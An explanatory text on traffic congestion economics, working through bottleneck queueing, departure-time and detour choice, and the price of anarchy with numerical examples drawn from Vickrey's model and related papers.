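Even small changes in departure time can fail to help. Bar-Gera, Boyles and Ravner (2026), in *Departure Time Choice with Parametric Heterogeneity*, analyse drivers who follow the timing test from one day to the next. These drivers need to know only whether the queue is getting better or worse around the time they arrive. Suppose the test leads many of them to leave slightly earlier, in the same order as before. The bottleneck still lets them through at the same rate, so each arrives at the same time as before but spends longer in the queue. Those who leave slightly later also arrive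 when they did before, but with a shorter wait. Bar-Gera and colleagues prove that if drivers keep adjusting in this way, a queue that starts even slightly away from equilibrium never settles into it.

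## How do the length and shape of a surge in demand affect each response?

A detour becomes worthwhile only after traffic has exceeded capacity long enough for a queue to form. How much operators can save by leaving later depends on how soon the road has room again. Both effects are easier to see in a game where departure times are fixed and operators choose only their routes.

Scarsini, Schröder and Tomala analyse such a game in *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games with Seasonal Flows* (2016). At each time step, a new group of operators, called a generation, leaves the same origin for the same destination. Each operator picks the route that gets it there soonest, knowing what everyone ahead of it has chosen. Road r takes τ_r steps to travel when empty and ends in a bottleneck that lets out at most γ_r vehicles per step. If two vehicles enter a road together, the one from the earlier generation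 leaves first, and a fixed order decides between members of the same generation.

On parallel roads, which share only their two ends, a lower-ranked operator can never delay a higher-ranked one. The first operator can take the fastest road, the second can take the best road given that choice, and so on down the ranking. No operator can then do better by switching roads, so the game always has a pure equilibrium, but one may not exist when vehicles in a queue also choose when to leave.

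In this game, γ with a subscript is a capacity. It has nothing to do with γ, the cost of arriving late.

### How long a surge must last

Suppose δ operators set out at every step and all take the fastest road, which lets out only γ₁ of them. By the detour test, the next-fastest road pays once the wait reaches τ₂ − τ₁ steps, when the queue contains γ₁(τ₂ − τ₁) vehicles. The queue grows by δ − γ₁ per step, so the time it takes to reach that length is

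T₁ = γ₁(τ₂ − τ₁)/(δ − γ₁).

In the earlier bottleneck example, 75 vehicles a minute arrive at a road that passes 50, and the detour is 12 minutes longer. The formula gives T₁ = 50 × 12/25 = 24 minutes, which is when the detour began to save time. With 100 vehicles a minute, T₁ would be 12 minutes, but with 55 it would be two hours. If the surge ends before T₁, the detour never saves time, because the wait starts to shrink before it reaches 12 minutes.

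A third road takes longer to become worthwhile than its length alone would suggest, because the second road slows the growth of the queues. The extra time is

T₂ − T₁ = (γ₁ + γ₂)(τ₃ − τ₂)/(δ − γ₁ − γ₂).

Suppose the detour in the example passes only 15 vehicles a minute, and a third road takes 20 minutes longer than the direct one. From minute 24, the first two roads together pass 65 vehicles a minute, so their queues grow by a total of 10 a minute, down from 25. The third road becomes worthwhile 52 minutes later, at minute 76. The surge lasts only 40 minutes, so nobody would use the third road.

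### A planner would use the detour sooner

Now suppose the detour has room for everyone who wants it. Self-interested drivers ignore it until minute 24. After that, 25 a minute take it and 50 a minute stay on the direct road, which keeps the wait at 12 minutes until the surge ends at minute 40. The queue is gone by minute 64. In total, drivers spend 24,000 minutes queueing and 4,800 extra minutes driving on the detour, compared with 40,000 minutes queueing if there were no detour.

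A planner who could assign routes would send 25 drivers a minute on the detour from the start until minute 34. A small queue would then form and disappear by minute 46. The detour would add 10,200 minutes of driving and the queue 900 minutes of waiting, a total of 11,100 instead of 28,800.

The planner starts sooner because a driver who joins a queue early delays many others. Without the detour, a driver who joins at minute 10 waits only 5 minutes but also delays each of the 3,250 later drivers by a fiftieth of a minute. Together these delays add up to 70 minutes, the time from when the driver joins until the queue clears at minute 80. A driver who joins at minute 70 also waits 5 minutes but adds only 10 minutes to the total. *A Theoretical Analysis on Dynamic Marginal Cost* (Kuwahara, 2002) shows that the total delay a driver adds is more closely related to how long the congestion lasts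 than the driver's own delay is.

The planner lets a queue form at the end because a driver who joins after minute 34 adds less than 12 minutes to the total, so the detour would add more time than it saved. *System optimum dynamic traffic assignment graphical solution method for a congested freeway* (2006) solves a larger version of this problem, in which vehicles can leave a motorway for a grid of surface streets.

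With these numbers, the planner would use the detour in any surge longer than 6 minutes, while self-interested drivers would use it only if the surge lasted more than 24 minutes. In a 20-minute surge, no driver would gain by taking the detour, but if some drivers took it, the total time lost by all drivers would fall by almost half.

### Steady traffic at full capacity

If demand stays at the combined capacity of all the roads, the queues from the first few steps never go away. Suppose two operators set out at every step and there are two roads, each with a capacity of 1. The fast road takes one step when empty and the slow road takes two.

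The first operator takes the fast road and arrives after one step. The second needs two steps whether it waits one step for the fast road or takes the slow road. If it chooses the fast road, the next generation finds one vehicle still in line. From then on, one operator takes each road at every step and each needs two steps, for a total of 4 steps per generation. If the second operator in every generation took the slow road instead, the total would stay at 3 steps.

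A planner would also send one operator down each road at every step, so in the long run the two traffic patterns are identical. The only difference is the vehicle left in line at the start. A planner who took over later could not clear that queue, because two vehicles arrive at every step and the roads can let out only two. Sending an extra vehicle down the slow road would move the queue there.

The same thing happens with any number of parallel roads. In the worst equilibrium, queues on the shorter roads grow until each takes as long as the longest road does when empty. Operators then start to use the longest road too, and the queues stop growing because the roads together can carry everyone. Scarsini and colleagues prove that from then on, every operator's travel time equals that of the longest road when empty. If demand is below total capacity, the same result holds with the longest road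 needed to carry that demand.

The price of anarchy can therefore be almost as large as the ratio between the longest and shortest travel times. Suppose one road takes 1 step and lets out 100 vehicles per step, another takes 10 steps and lets out 1, and 101 operators set out at every step. Each generation's total travel time, including waiting, is 100 + 10 = 110 steps at the optimum and 1,010 at the worst equilibrium, about nine times as much. But selfish route choice does this much harm only if the surge is very long. By the surge-length formula, the worst equilibrium takes 100 × 9/1 = 900 steps to reach, and after 100 steps the wait on the fast road is only one step.

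### Six departures at once

Scarsini and colleagues also let demand rise and fall in a repeating cycle, with an average equal to total capacity. In their example, the two roads are the same as before, but all six operators in each three-step cycle set out in the first step, so the departures are (6, 0, 0) instead of (2, 2, 2).

The table gives each operator's road and its travel time, including any wait.

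| Operator | Optimum | Worst equilibrium, first cycle | Worst equilibrium, later cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast, 1 | fast, 1 | fast, 2 |
| 2 | slow, 2 | fast, 2 | slow, 2 |
| 3 | fast, 2 | slow, 2 | fast, 3 |
| 4 | slow, 3 | fast, 3 | slow, 3 |
| 5 | fast, 3 | slow, 3 | fast, 4 |
| 6 | slow, 4 | fast, 4 | slow, 4 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 18 |

With even departures, the total cost over three steps would be 9 in the optimum and 12 in the worst equilibrium. Bunching adds 6 to each, raising them to 15 and 18.

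In the first cycle, the selfish operators do as well as the planner's. But operator 6, who would need four steps on either road, picks the fast one, which puts four vehicles on a road that can let out only three before the next generation arrives. The one left over delays each of the next three vehicles on the fast road by a step, and the same happens in every later cycle. Operator 6 could have prevented this by taking the slow road, without arriving any later.

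A fourth step without departures would also prevent it. All four vehicles would have time to leave the fast road, so every generation would find empty roads and the total would be 15 per cycle even in the worst equilibrium. Roads that empty every night have such a break, so a queue from Monday's rush hour does not delay Tuesday's traffic.

### Measuring how uneven departures are

Scarsini and colleagues measure bunching by D, the smallest number of postponements that would make departures equal across all the steps of a cycle. Each postponement moves one operator to the next step from a step with more departures than the roads can carry. An operator postponed from the last step of a cycle moves to the first step of the next cycle. For departures of (6, 0, 0), four postponements give (2, 4, 0) and two more give (2, 2, 2), so D is 6.

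They prove that on parallel roads, with K steps in a cycle and average demand equal to total capacity, the long-run costs per cycle are

optimum = K × (sum of γ_r τ_r over all roads) + D,

worst equilibrium = K × (total capacity) × (longest τ_r) + D.

The proof postpones one departure at a time. If more operators set out than the roads can carry, at least one has to queue. The last operator to queue is made to leave one step later, at the head of the next generation. It can use the same road and arrive at the same time as before, having waited one step less, and nobody else is affected. The total therefore falls by 1 with each postponement until departures are even. For the worst equilibrium, the proof must also show that indifferent operators choose a road with a queue, as operator 6 did.

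The next table applies the formulas to the same two roads with a cycle of four steps and eight operators.

| Departures | D | Optimum | Worst equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 12 | 16 | 1.33 |
| 3, 1, 3, 1 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 1.29 |
| 4, 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 1.29 |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 12 | 24 | 28 | 1.17 |

In each of the three middle rows, demand exceeds capacity by a total of two operators. D is twice as high for (3, 3, 1, 1) because the quiet steps come later, so the extra operators wait longer for room. In general, if departures exceed capacity by x for L steps and then fall short of it by x for L steps, D is xL², so the waiting caused by such a surge is proportional to its height and to the square of its length.

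The ratio between the two costs falls as departures become more bunched, but only because D adds the same amount to both. The planner cannot change departure times either, so people also have to queue under the planner's routing. Operators choose no better, so selfish routing still wastes 4 per cycle in every row.

Static models show a similar pattern as traffic grows. *When is selfish routing bad?* proves that the price of anarchy approaches 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic if each road's travel time is a polynomial function of its load. With other smooth cost functions, the price of anarchy can stay clearly above 1 at every traffic level, even on a network with only three links. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) cites work on Boston, London and New York in which the price of anarchy is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates at intermediate levels and returns to 1 as traffic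 increases further.

### What postponing could save

In the optimum for (6, 0, 0), operators 3 and 4 each queue for one step, and operators 5 and 6 each queue for two. If they waited at the origin instead, they would still arrive when they do now and would save a total of 6 steps of queueing, which accounts for all of D.

The model doesn't count postponement as a loss, so D is an upper limit on the net saving from evening out departures. A driver may not mind an extra half hour at home, but a loaded delivery van waiting at the depot still needs a driver. If a step at the origin counted 40 per cent as much as a step in the queue, the saving would fall from 6 to 3.6. The model also leaves out preferred arrival times. Operators 5 and 6 still arrive two steps after the first vehicle on their road, however late they leave, and they may mind that more than the queueing.

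The order in which operators postpone also matters. Operators 5 and 6 have nobody behind them on their roads, so they can leave later without losing their places. If operator 3 alone left a step later, operator 5 would get ahead of it on the fast road, and operator 3 would queue for just as long and arrive a step later. Operator 3 can postpone without losing its place only after operator 5 has postponed.

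### Short peaks, long plateaus and lost capacity

The bottleneck that passes 50 vehicles a minute, with its 12-minute detour, can show how these results apply to different kinds of congestion. The table compares three cases:

- a short peak, in which 75 vehicles a minute arrive for 20 minutes, followed by 25 a minute;
- a long plateau, with the same rates but a surge of two hours;
- a temporary loss of capacity, in which 40 vehicles a minute arrive throughout, but an accident cuts capacity to 25 a minute for the first 40 minutes.

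The figures assume that nobody else takes the detour.

| Case | Longest wait (minutes) | Detour pays when leaving between | Queue gone at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short peak | 10 | never | minute 40 |
| Long plateau | 60 | minutes 24 and 216 | minute 240 |
| Lost capacity | 15 | minutes 20 and 40 | minute 100 |

In the short peak, a self-interested driver can gain only by changing departure time. A driver who leaves at minute 20 queues for 10 minutes and arrives at minute 30. By leaving at minute 40 instead, the driver avoids the queue but arrives 10 minutes later. If the driver wanted to arrive at minute 30, leaving later is better whenever γ, the cost of lateness, is below α.

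On the plateau, many drivers would take the detour, and if it has enough room they would keep the wait at 12 minutes from minute 24 to minute 120. The queue would clear by minute 144. A driver who wants to arrive at minute 42 could avoid the queue by leaving at minute 144, but would be 102 minutes late to save 12 minutes of queueing, which is worthwhile only if γ is below about 0.12α. Leaving at minute 0 would make the driver 42 minutes early, which is worthwhile if β is below about 0.29α. A driver who wants to arrive at minute 127 would be only 17 minutes late by waiting for the queue to clear, and would gain if γ were below about 0.7α. On a long plateau, changing departure time therefore mainly suits drivers who travel near its beginning or end, and the rest can do little better than take the detour.

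When a road loses capacity, a driver's wait depends on how many vehicles the road lets through while the driver is in the queue. Pham and Sering (2020), in *Dynamic Equilibria in Time-Varying Networks*, include this effect in a model where drivers choose routes and capacities change over time. In the accident example, the wait is longest for a driver who joins at minute 25, behind 375 vehicles. The road still lets through only 25 vehicles a minute, so the driver waits 15 minutes. At minute 40, the queue has grown to 600 vehicles, but the road again lets through 50 a minute, so the wait is only 12 minutes. The queue takes another hour to clear because normal traffic leaves room for only 10 extra vehicles a minute.

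Pham and Sering assume that everyone knows all changes in capacity in advance. In their example, the capacity of one road drops from 2 to 1, and drivers start to use a detour only after a queue has built up there. With the same foresight, drivers in the accident example would use the detour only between minutes 20 and 28, because those who set out later would know that the road would be fully open again by the time they reached the front of the queue. Only 120 drivers would take the detour, and the queue would clear at minute 88 instead of minute 100.

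Drivers rarely know when an accident will happen or how long it will block the road. *Trip-timing decisions with traffic incidents* (Fosgerau and Lindsey, 2013) studies drivers choosing departure times under this uncertainty. Drivers cannot leave early to avoid an accident that has not happened yet, but those who hear of it at home can wait. Those already on the road can only reroute, and they may misjudge the delay. If nobody has taken the detour, a driver who joins the queue at minute 39 sees 585 vehicles ahead and 25 a minute getting through, and so would expect to wait about 23 minutes. The real wait is about 12 minutes, so a driver who took a 20-minute detour would lose 8 minutes.

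## What happens when everyone can change both departure time and route?

If every driver can change both departure time and route, the queues adjust until neither change would help anyone. The length of each queue therefore depends on the conditions under which a single driver would gain by changing. Vickrey worked this out for a single road in 1969. *Dynamic User Equilibrium Departure Time and Route Choice on Idealized Traffic Arterials* (1984) added the choice of route, and *Departure Time and Route Choice* (Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey, 1986) extended Vickrey's analysis to several parallel roads.

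### One road

Suppose N identical drivers must pass a bottleneck with capacity s, and all want to arrive at 9:00. In equilibrium they all have the same cost, because a driver with a higher cost could switch to a lower-cost driver's departure time. The bottleneck runs at capacity from the first arrival to the last, so the peak lasts N/s.

The first driver meets no queue and pays only for being early. The last driver also meets no queue, since anyone at the end of a queue with nobody behind could leave home later and still arrive at the same time. That driver pays only for being late. The two costs must be equal, so

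β × (earliness of the first driver) = γ × (lateness of the last driver).

The earliness and the lateness add up to N/s. The first driver is therefore early by γ/(β + γ) of the peak and the last is late by β/(β + γ) of it, and each pays

cost per driver = δN/s, where δ = βγ/(β + γ).

Everyone else has the same total cost, split between queueing and schedule cost. The driver who arrives at exactly 9:00 has no schedule cost, so the whole cost comes from queueing, and this driver has the longest wait, δN/(αs).

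The timing test for a single operator implies that early arrivers must leave at a rate of sα/(α − β) and late arrivers at sα/(α + γ).

With α = 10, β = 5 and γ = 20 an hour, δ is 4. If 6,000 drivers share a road with a capacity of 3,000 an hour, the peak lasts two hours and each driver's cost is 8. Drivers leave home at a rate of 6,000 an hour from 7:24 to 8:12, then at 1,000 an hour until 9:24. The table shows five of them, again ignoring the driving time on an empty road.

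| Leaves | Waits (minutes) | Arrives | Queueing cost | Schedule cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | 0 | 7:24 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 7:48 | 24 | 8:12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 8:12 | 48 | 9:00 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 8:48 | 24 | 9:12 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9:24 | 0 | 9:24 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A driver who waits 48 minutes may envy the one who sails through at 7:24, but that driver arrives 96 minutes too early.

Queueing makes up half of the total cost. The wait rises linearly with arrival time from zero to 48 minutes, then falls linearly back to zero. Because the bottleneck lets through the same number of drivers every minute, the average wait is half the longest, or 24 minutes, which costs an average of 4 per driver. Schedule costs average another 4 per driver, so queueing and schedule costs each total 24,000 for all drivers. Small points out that measuring congestion by travel times alone misses the schedule costs.

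The cost does not depend on the value of travel time, α. If α were 20 instead of 10, drivers would try harder to avoid the queue and would leave at 4,000 an hour at first and then at 1,500. The longest wait would drop to 24 minutes, but each minute of it would cost twice as much, so each driver's total cost would still be 8. Arrival times would not change, because the bottleneck fixes them.

A planner could eliminate the queue by having each driver leave home later by exactly the time they now spend in it. Everyone would arrive at the same minute as before, and the total cost would fall from 48,000 to 24,000, so the price of anarchy is 2. Self-interested drivers would not keep to this timetable, because the driver who arrives at 9:00 would have no cost while the first and last would still have a cost of 8. The others would all leave a little earlier or later to arrive closer to 9:00.

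### When people want to arrive at different times

*William Vickrey and Transportation Economics* (Hawkins, 2018) recounts Vickrey's example of 7,200 commuters whose preferred times for passing the bottleneck are spread evenly between 8:00 and 9:00. They value a minute at home at 2 cents, a minute in the queue at nothing, and a minute at work at 1 cent before they need to be there and 4 cents after. In the notation used here, α is 2 cents a minute, β is 1 and γ is 2.

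If the bottleneck passes at least 120 vehicles a minute, everyone can travel on time. With less capacity, a queue forms, and the commuter who wants to pass at 8:40 has the longest wait. Commuters who prefer an earlier time pass before it, and those who prefer a later time pass after it. At 60 vehicles a minute, the peak would run from 7:20 to 9:20, and the longest wait would be 40 minutes.

In the example with 6,000 drivers, suppose their preferred arrival times are spread evenly from 8:12 to 9:12 instead of all being 9:00. The queue does not change. The formula in *Morning Commute with Competing Modes and Distributed Demand* (Gonzales and Daganzo, 2011) still gives a longest wait of 48 minutes, because that wait depends on how many drivers the queue delays, not on how far apart their preferred times are. The driver who wants to arrive at 9:00 waits longest.

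Schedule costs do change. Drivers now pass the bottleneck in the order of their preferred times. *A new look at departure time choice equilibrium models with heterogeneous users* (Akamatsu, Wada and colleagues, 2020) calls this the "first-in-first-work" principle. The first driver still arrives at 7:24 but wanted to arrive at 8:12, so is 48 minutes early instead of 96. Total schedule cost halves to 12,000, while queueing still costs 24,000. Total cost now differs between drivers, from 4 for those at either end of the peak to 8 for the one who wants to arrive at 9:00, but none of them can reduce it by changing departure time.

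If the preferred times covered two full hours, only 3,000 drivers an hour would want to arrive, and nobody would have to queue. But in this model the queue does not shrink gradually as preferred times spread out. With a spread of 110 minutes, drivers are hardly ever more than a few minutes early or late, and schedule costs are only 2,000, but the longest wait is still 48 minutes and queueing still costs 24,000. A planner who removed the queue would cut the total from 26,000 to 2,000. Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026), in *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, note that the ratio between these totals is always 2 when everyone has the same preferred time, but can be arbitrarily large when preferred times are spread evenly.

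The jump at two hours is abrupt because schedule costs in the model are linear. Arriving a minute closer to the preferred time is worth β whether a driver is an hour early or two minutes early. Drivers stop moving towards their preferred times only when each minute gained adds half a minute of queueing, so even small mismatches support a long queue. If people barely minded being a few minutes early or late, which seems more plausible, the queue would grow more slowly and the jump would be less abrupt.

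### Adding a detour

Suppose the 6,000 drivers, who again all want to arrive at 9:00, can also take a detour. It takes 20 minutes longer than the direct road and has its own bottleneck, with a capacity of 1,500 an hour. The extra driving costs each driver 3.33.

Drivers gain nothing from the detour while the cost of using the direct road is below the detour's cost of 3.33. With N drivers on the direct road, the cost to each is 4N/3000, which reaches 3.33 when N is 2,500. Up to that number, everybody stays on the direct road and adjusts only their departure time.

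With more drivers, both roads must cost the same in equilibrium. If N₁ drivers take the direct road and N₂ take the detour,

4N₁/3000 = 3.33 + 4N₂/1500.

For 6,000 drivers, this gives about 4,833 on the direct road and 1,167 on the detour. The detour lowers each driver's cost from 8 to 6.44 and the total cost from 48,000 to about 38,667.

| | Direct road | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 4,833 | 1,167 |
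| First arrival | 7:43 | 8:23 |
| Last arrival | 9:19 | 9:09 |
| Longest wait (minutes) | 39 | 19 |

Detour drivers arrive only between about 37 minutes before 9:00 and 9 minutes after. The extra driving accounts for 3.33 of their total cost of 6.44, and the remaining 3.11 equals the cost of arriving either 37 minutes early or 9 minutes late. The queue on the direct road exceeds 20 minutes between these same times. While both roads are in use, the wait on the direct road is exactly 20 minutes longer than the wait on the detour, so two drivers who leave home together arrive together whichever roads they choose.

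The 20-minute detour is worthwhile only for drivers who arrive near 9:00, because those who arrive much earlier or later already avoid the worst of the queue. It therefore carries less than a fifth of the traffic, although it has a third of the combined capacity. The detour also helps drivers who stay on the direct road, because it shortens the peak there from 120 minutes to 97, and the first and last drivers arrive closer to 9:00.

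The extra driving time also explains why the detour's queue clears ten minutes before the direct road's. *Strategic Arrivals into Queueing Networks* (Honnappa and Jain, 2011) studies a similar game without detours, in which users choose when to arrive and which of several queues to join, as people downloading large files might choose an hour and a server. These users have no preferred time but want to be served soon and not wait long. In the game's only equilibrium, all queues finish at the same moment, because anyone still waiting in one queue after another had emptied would have done better to join the empty one. On the two roads, drivers in the last ten minutes of the peak stay on the direct road even though the detour has no queue, because the detour takes 20 minutes longer to drive and the remaining queue delays them by less than that.

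A spread of preferred times also affects the detour. The table gives the equilibrium for four cases, each with 6,000 drivers and evenly spread preferred times.

| Preferred arrival times | Longest wait on the direct road (minutes) | Drivers on the detour | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| all at 9:00 | 39 | 1,167 | 6.44 |
| over 60 minutes | 39 | 1,167 | 4.44 |
| over 90 minutes | 20 | 875 | 2.81 |
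| over 120 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If preferred arrival times are spread over 60 minutes, drivers want to arrive at a rate of 6,000 an hour, but the two roads together can pass only 4,500. Both roads therefore have queues, and the same number of drivers take the detour as when everyone wants to arrive at 9:00. If the spread is 90 minutes, the rate falls to 4,000 an hour and the detour never has a queue, so nobody waits more than 20 minutes on the direct road. In the middle of the peak, everyone arrives on time, after either a 20-minute wait or 20 minutes of extra driving.

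Gonzales and Daganzo analyse this last pattern for commuters who can either drive or take public transport that does not get stuck in traffic. Commuters use public transport only in the middle of the peak, but it benefits everyone the queue would otherwise have delayed, including those who drive at the beginning and end of the peak.

### Why the right number of drivers take the detour

Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey (1990), in *Departure time and route choice for the morning commute*, found that equilibrium puts the same number of drivers on each road as the system optimum does, and that all of the waste is in the queues. On Pigou's two roads, by contrast, too many drivers take the road that gets crowded.

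To prove this, let c_r be the cost of the extra driving on road r, which is 0 for the direct road and 3.33 for the detour. Let N_r be the number of drivers on the road and s_r its capacity. In equilibrium, each of these drivers pays

c_r + δN_r/s_r,

and this is the same for every road in use. An unused road would cost at least as much, even when empty.

The planner's solution has no queues, because a driver who would have to wait can leave home later and arrive at the same time. That leaves the extra driving and the schedule costs. The N_r drivers need the bottleneck for N_r/s_r hours, and the planner has to decide how much of that time should fall before 9:00. If the first driver had a higher schedule cost than the last, the planner could move that driver to the end of the peak and save the difference, and the same holds the other way round. At the optimum, both therefore have the same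 schedule cost, δN_r/s_r, as they do in equilibrium. The average schedule cost is half of that, since it falls in a straight line to zero at 9:00 and rises in a straight line afterwards. The total cost is

sum over all roads of [c_r N_r + δN_r²/(2s_r)].

If the planner adds a driver to road r, this total rises by c_r + δN_r/s_r. The planner should divide the drivers so that this increase is the same for every road in use and no smaller for any unused road. This is also the equilibrium condition, and only one division of the drivers satisfies it, because each road's increase goes up with the number of drivers on it. Self-interested drivers therefore divide themselves among the roads in the same numbers as the planner would choose.

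The two conditions agree because a trip at the very beginning or end of the peak has the same cost in both cases. The planner puts an extra driver there, where the driver delays nobody and bears the full cost of the trip. In equilibrium, there is no queue at those times either, and every other driver's cost has to match the cost of travelling then.

The proof works for any number of parallel roads. It also doesn't require β and γ to be constant, as long as all drivers have the same schedule costs and an equilibrium exists. The cost at the edge of the peak then still equals both each driver's cost in equilibrium and the amount one more driver would add to total cost at the optimum.

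In the example, the planner also sends 4,833 drivers along the direct road and 1,167 along the detour, and they arrive at the same times as in equilibrium. The total cost is about 21,278, compared with 38,667 in equilibrium. The difference of 17,389 is entirely the cost of queueing, about 15,574 on the direct road and 1,815 on the detour.

### What a static model would miss

A smaller version of the example allows an exact contrast with Pigou's. Suppose there are only 2,500 drivers and the detour has unlimited capacity. A trip on the direct road costs 3.33 if all of them take it and half as much if half of them do. The detour always costs 3.33. These are Pigou's two roads, with a cost of 3.33 in place of 60 minutes. In equilibrium everybody takes the direct road, and the total cost is about 8,333.

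A planner who can change only routes would send half the drivers on the detour, as in Pigou's example, and cut the equilibrium total by a quarter, to 6,250. A planner who can also change departure times would send all 2,500 drivers on the direct road, timed so that nobody queues, for a total of about 4,167, half the equilibrium total. Sending drivers on the detour therefore lowers the total only if those on the direct road would still queue.

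The same distinction applies to the 6,000 drivers if a planner can assign roads but drivers still choose when to leave. One more driver on the direct road lengthens its peak and adds 6.44 to the combined cost of the 4,833 others there. One more driver on the detour adds only 3.11 to the combined cost of the others on that road. The planner would therefore put about 1,583 drivers on the detour instead of 1,167. Each driver's cost would then be 7.56 on the detour and 5.89 on the direct road, so the planner would have to stop detour drivers from switching back.

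All this would reduce the total from 38,667 to about 37,972, a saving of less than 2 per cent. Removing the queues while keeping everyone on their current road saves 45 per cent. A static model based only on the average cost of each road would show only the smaller saving.

Routing still matters when departure times are fixed, despite the result of Arnott and colleagues. In the earlier example with fixed times, a planner gained a great deal by using the detour sooner than self-interested drivers did. When drivers can also choose when to leave, they spread their trips over the peak on their own, so a planner who controls only routes has much less to gain.

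### Drivers with different costs

The proof assumes identical drivers. Describing a trip by its arrival time instead of its departure time makes it easier to see which differences between drivers matter. The arrival time, unlike the departure time, determines a driver's schedule cost, and the queueing delay is then the wait the driver must accept to arrive at that time.

Akamatsu and colleagues use this to show that the equilibrium at a single bottleneck solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Drivers end up with the arrival times that minimise the sum of their schedule costs, after dividing each driver's costs by that driver's α to convert them into equivalent minutes of queueing. The same reasoning covers parallel roads if the sum includes the extra driving time.

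If all drivers have the same α, dividing by it doesn't change the solution, and the equilibrium has the arrival pattern that a planner would choose, even if drivers differ in β, γ or preferred arrival time. If α differs between drivers, the equilibrium minimises a sum that gives drivers with a high α less weight than a planner would want.

On a single road, this can put drivers in the wrong order. Suppose 3,000 of the 6,000 drivers are commuters with the costs used so far, and the other 3,000 are business travellers with α = 30, β = 10 and γ = 40. All want to arrive at 9:00. The business travellers mind being early or late twice as much as the commuters do, but they mind queueing three times as much, so they travel at the edges of the peak to avoid the queue, and the commuters travel in the middle. Small gives the general rule that, in equilibrium, the drivers with the lowest ratios β/α and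 γ/α travel furthest from the preferred time, whereas a planner would put those with the lowest β and γ there.

If the planner removed the queue but kept this order, schedule costs would be 42,000. Putting the business travellers in the middle and the commuters at the edges would reduce them to 30,000. The equilibrium, including its queue, costs 68,000, so the price of anarchy is about 2.3 instead of 2. Honnappa and Jain also allow groups with different costs in their queueing game, and prove that its price of anarchy is at most 2 in one special case. The example shows that the price of anarchy on Vickrey's road can exceed 2 when drivers differ in this way.

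With two roads, a difference in α can also change how many drivers take the detour. Suppose 3,000 vans replace the 3,000 business travellers. An hour on the road costs twice as much for a van as for a commuter's car, so α is 20 for the vans, but β and γ are the same as for the commuters. In equilibrium, the vans use the direct road at the edges of the peak, where none of them waits more than 12 minutes. The commuters arrive between 8:23 and 9:09 on both roads.

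| | Equilibrium | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Commuters on the direct road | 2,333 | 1,833 |
| Commuters on the detour | 667 | 1,167 |
| Vans on the direct road | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Extra driving and schedule costs | 21,778 | 21,278 |
| Queueing costs | 14,889 | 0 |
| Total cost | 36,667 | 21,278 |

Too few commuters take the detour because the vans move to the edges of the peak, which shortens the queue in the middle and makes the direct road more attractive to commuters. As a result, the peak on the direct road lasts ten minutes longer than it should. The vans move only to avoid queueing. Without queues, they would have no more reason than the commuters to travel at the edges, and the planner would send another 500 commuters along the detour.

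The wrong split between routes adds only 500 to the total cost, about a thirtieth of what queueing adds. The theorem fails when costs differ, but in this example most of the waste still comes from departure timing.

When both responses are available in the example, the vans change their departure time and the commuters take the detour, which adds 20 minutes for everyone. The vans would rather be early or late than spend those 20 minutes on the road, while the commuters mind bad timing more in relation to driving. A high cost of lateness is therefore not enough to make an operator reroute if its cost of time on the road is also high.

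Small describes the results of Arnott, de Palma and Lindsey (1992), in *Route choice with heterogeneous drivers and group-specific congestion costs*, for two groups of drivers and two parallel bottlenecks. In equilibrium, both groups may use both roads, each group may use its own road, or one group may use a single road while the other uses both, as in the example with the vans. The optimum can also take any of these forms, but not necessarily the same one as the equilibrium, so a planner may need to change which group uses which road as well as the departure times.

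### When the choice of road or time affects capacity

Identical drivers can also split inefficiently between the roads if a queue reduces the capacity of its road. Small cites several papers in which capacity falls as the queue gets longer, for instance because the queue blocks other traffic in a dense street network. As a simple case, suppose any queue on the direct road cuts its capacity from 3,000 to 2,500 drivers an hour. In equilibrium, the direct road has a queue for the whole peak, so about 1,469 of the 6,000 drivers take the detour, and everyone's trip cost is 7.25. The planner keeps the full capacity by preventing any queue, and needs only 1,167 drivers on the detour. Too many drivers reroute in equilibrium because some are avoiding a loss of capacity that better timing would have prevented.

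Gonzales and Daganzo find another exception when the alternative takes space from the direct road, as a bus service does if it needs its own lane. The bottleneck then passes fewer cars while the buses run. The optimum may have a different ratio of early to late drivers than the equilibrium, unless preferred arrival times are spread evenly over the peak. If the buses have a separate right of way, the ratio is the same in both.

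## Do these results hold on larger networks, and does behaviour settle?

In the examples so far, each route had its own bottleneck. Most real routes merge and share roads, so a queue at one bottleneck affects when traffic arrives at the next. Some of the earlier results still hold, but drivers on shared roads also lose time in ways they wouldn't on parallel roads. An equilibrium is also a useful prediction only if drivers reach it by adjusting their choices from day to day, and with queues they may not.

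### A wider tunnel that helps nobody

Suppose 4,000 drivers from a northern suburb go through a tunnel and then over a bridge into the city. Another 2,000 drivers from an eastern suburb join them at the bridge, which can carry 3,000 vehicles an hour. Everyone must arrive by 9:00. As before, an hour of travel costs 10 and an hour of earliness costs 5.

If the tunnel is wide, only the bridge matters. The peak lasts two hours. The first driver arrives at 7:00 without queueing and has a cost of 10. In equilibrium every other driver has the same cost, and those who arrive at 9:00 have waited an hour at the bridge.

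Now suppose the tunnel passes only 3,000 vehicles an hour. The northern drivers still start arriving at 7:00 and have a cost of 10, but they now wait partly at the tunnel. Until 7:40 the tunnel lets out exactly as many vehicles as the bridge can carry, so the bridge has no queue. The first eastern driver arrives at 7:40, which is 80 minutes early and costs 6.67. In equilibrium, the other eastern drivers have the same cost.

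| | Tunnel passes 3,000 an hour | Tunnel passes 4,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of a northern driver who arrives at 9:00 | 20 minutes at the tunnel, 40 at the bridge | 60 minutes at the bridge |
| Wait of an eastern driver who arrives at 9:00 | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Cost per northern driver | 10 | 10 |
| Cost per eastern driver | 6.67 | 10 |
| Total cost | 53,333 | 60,000 |

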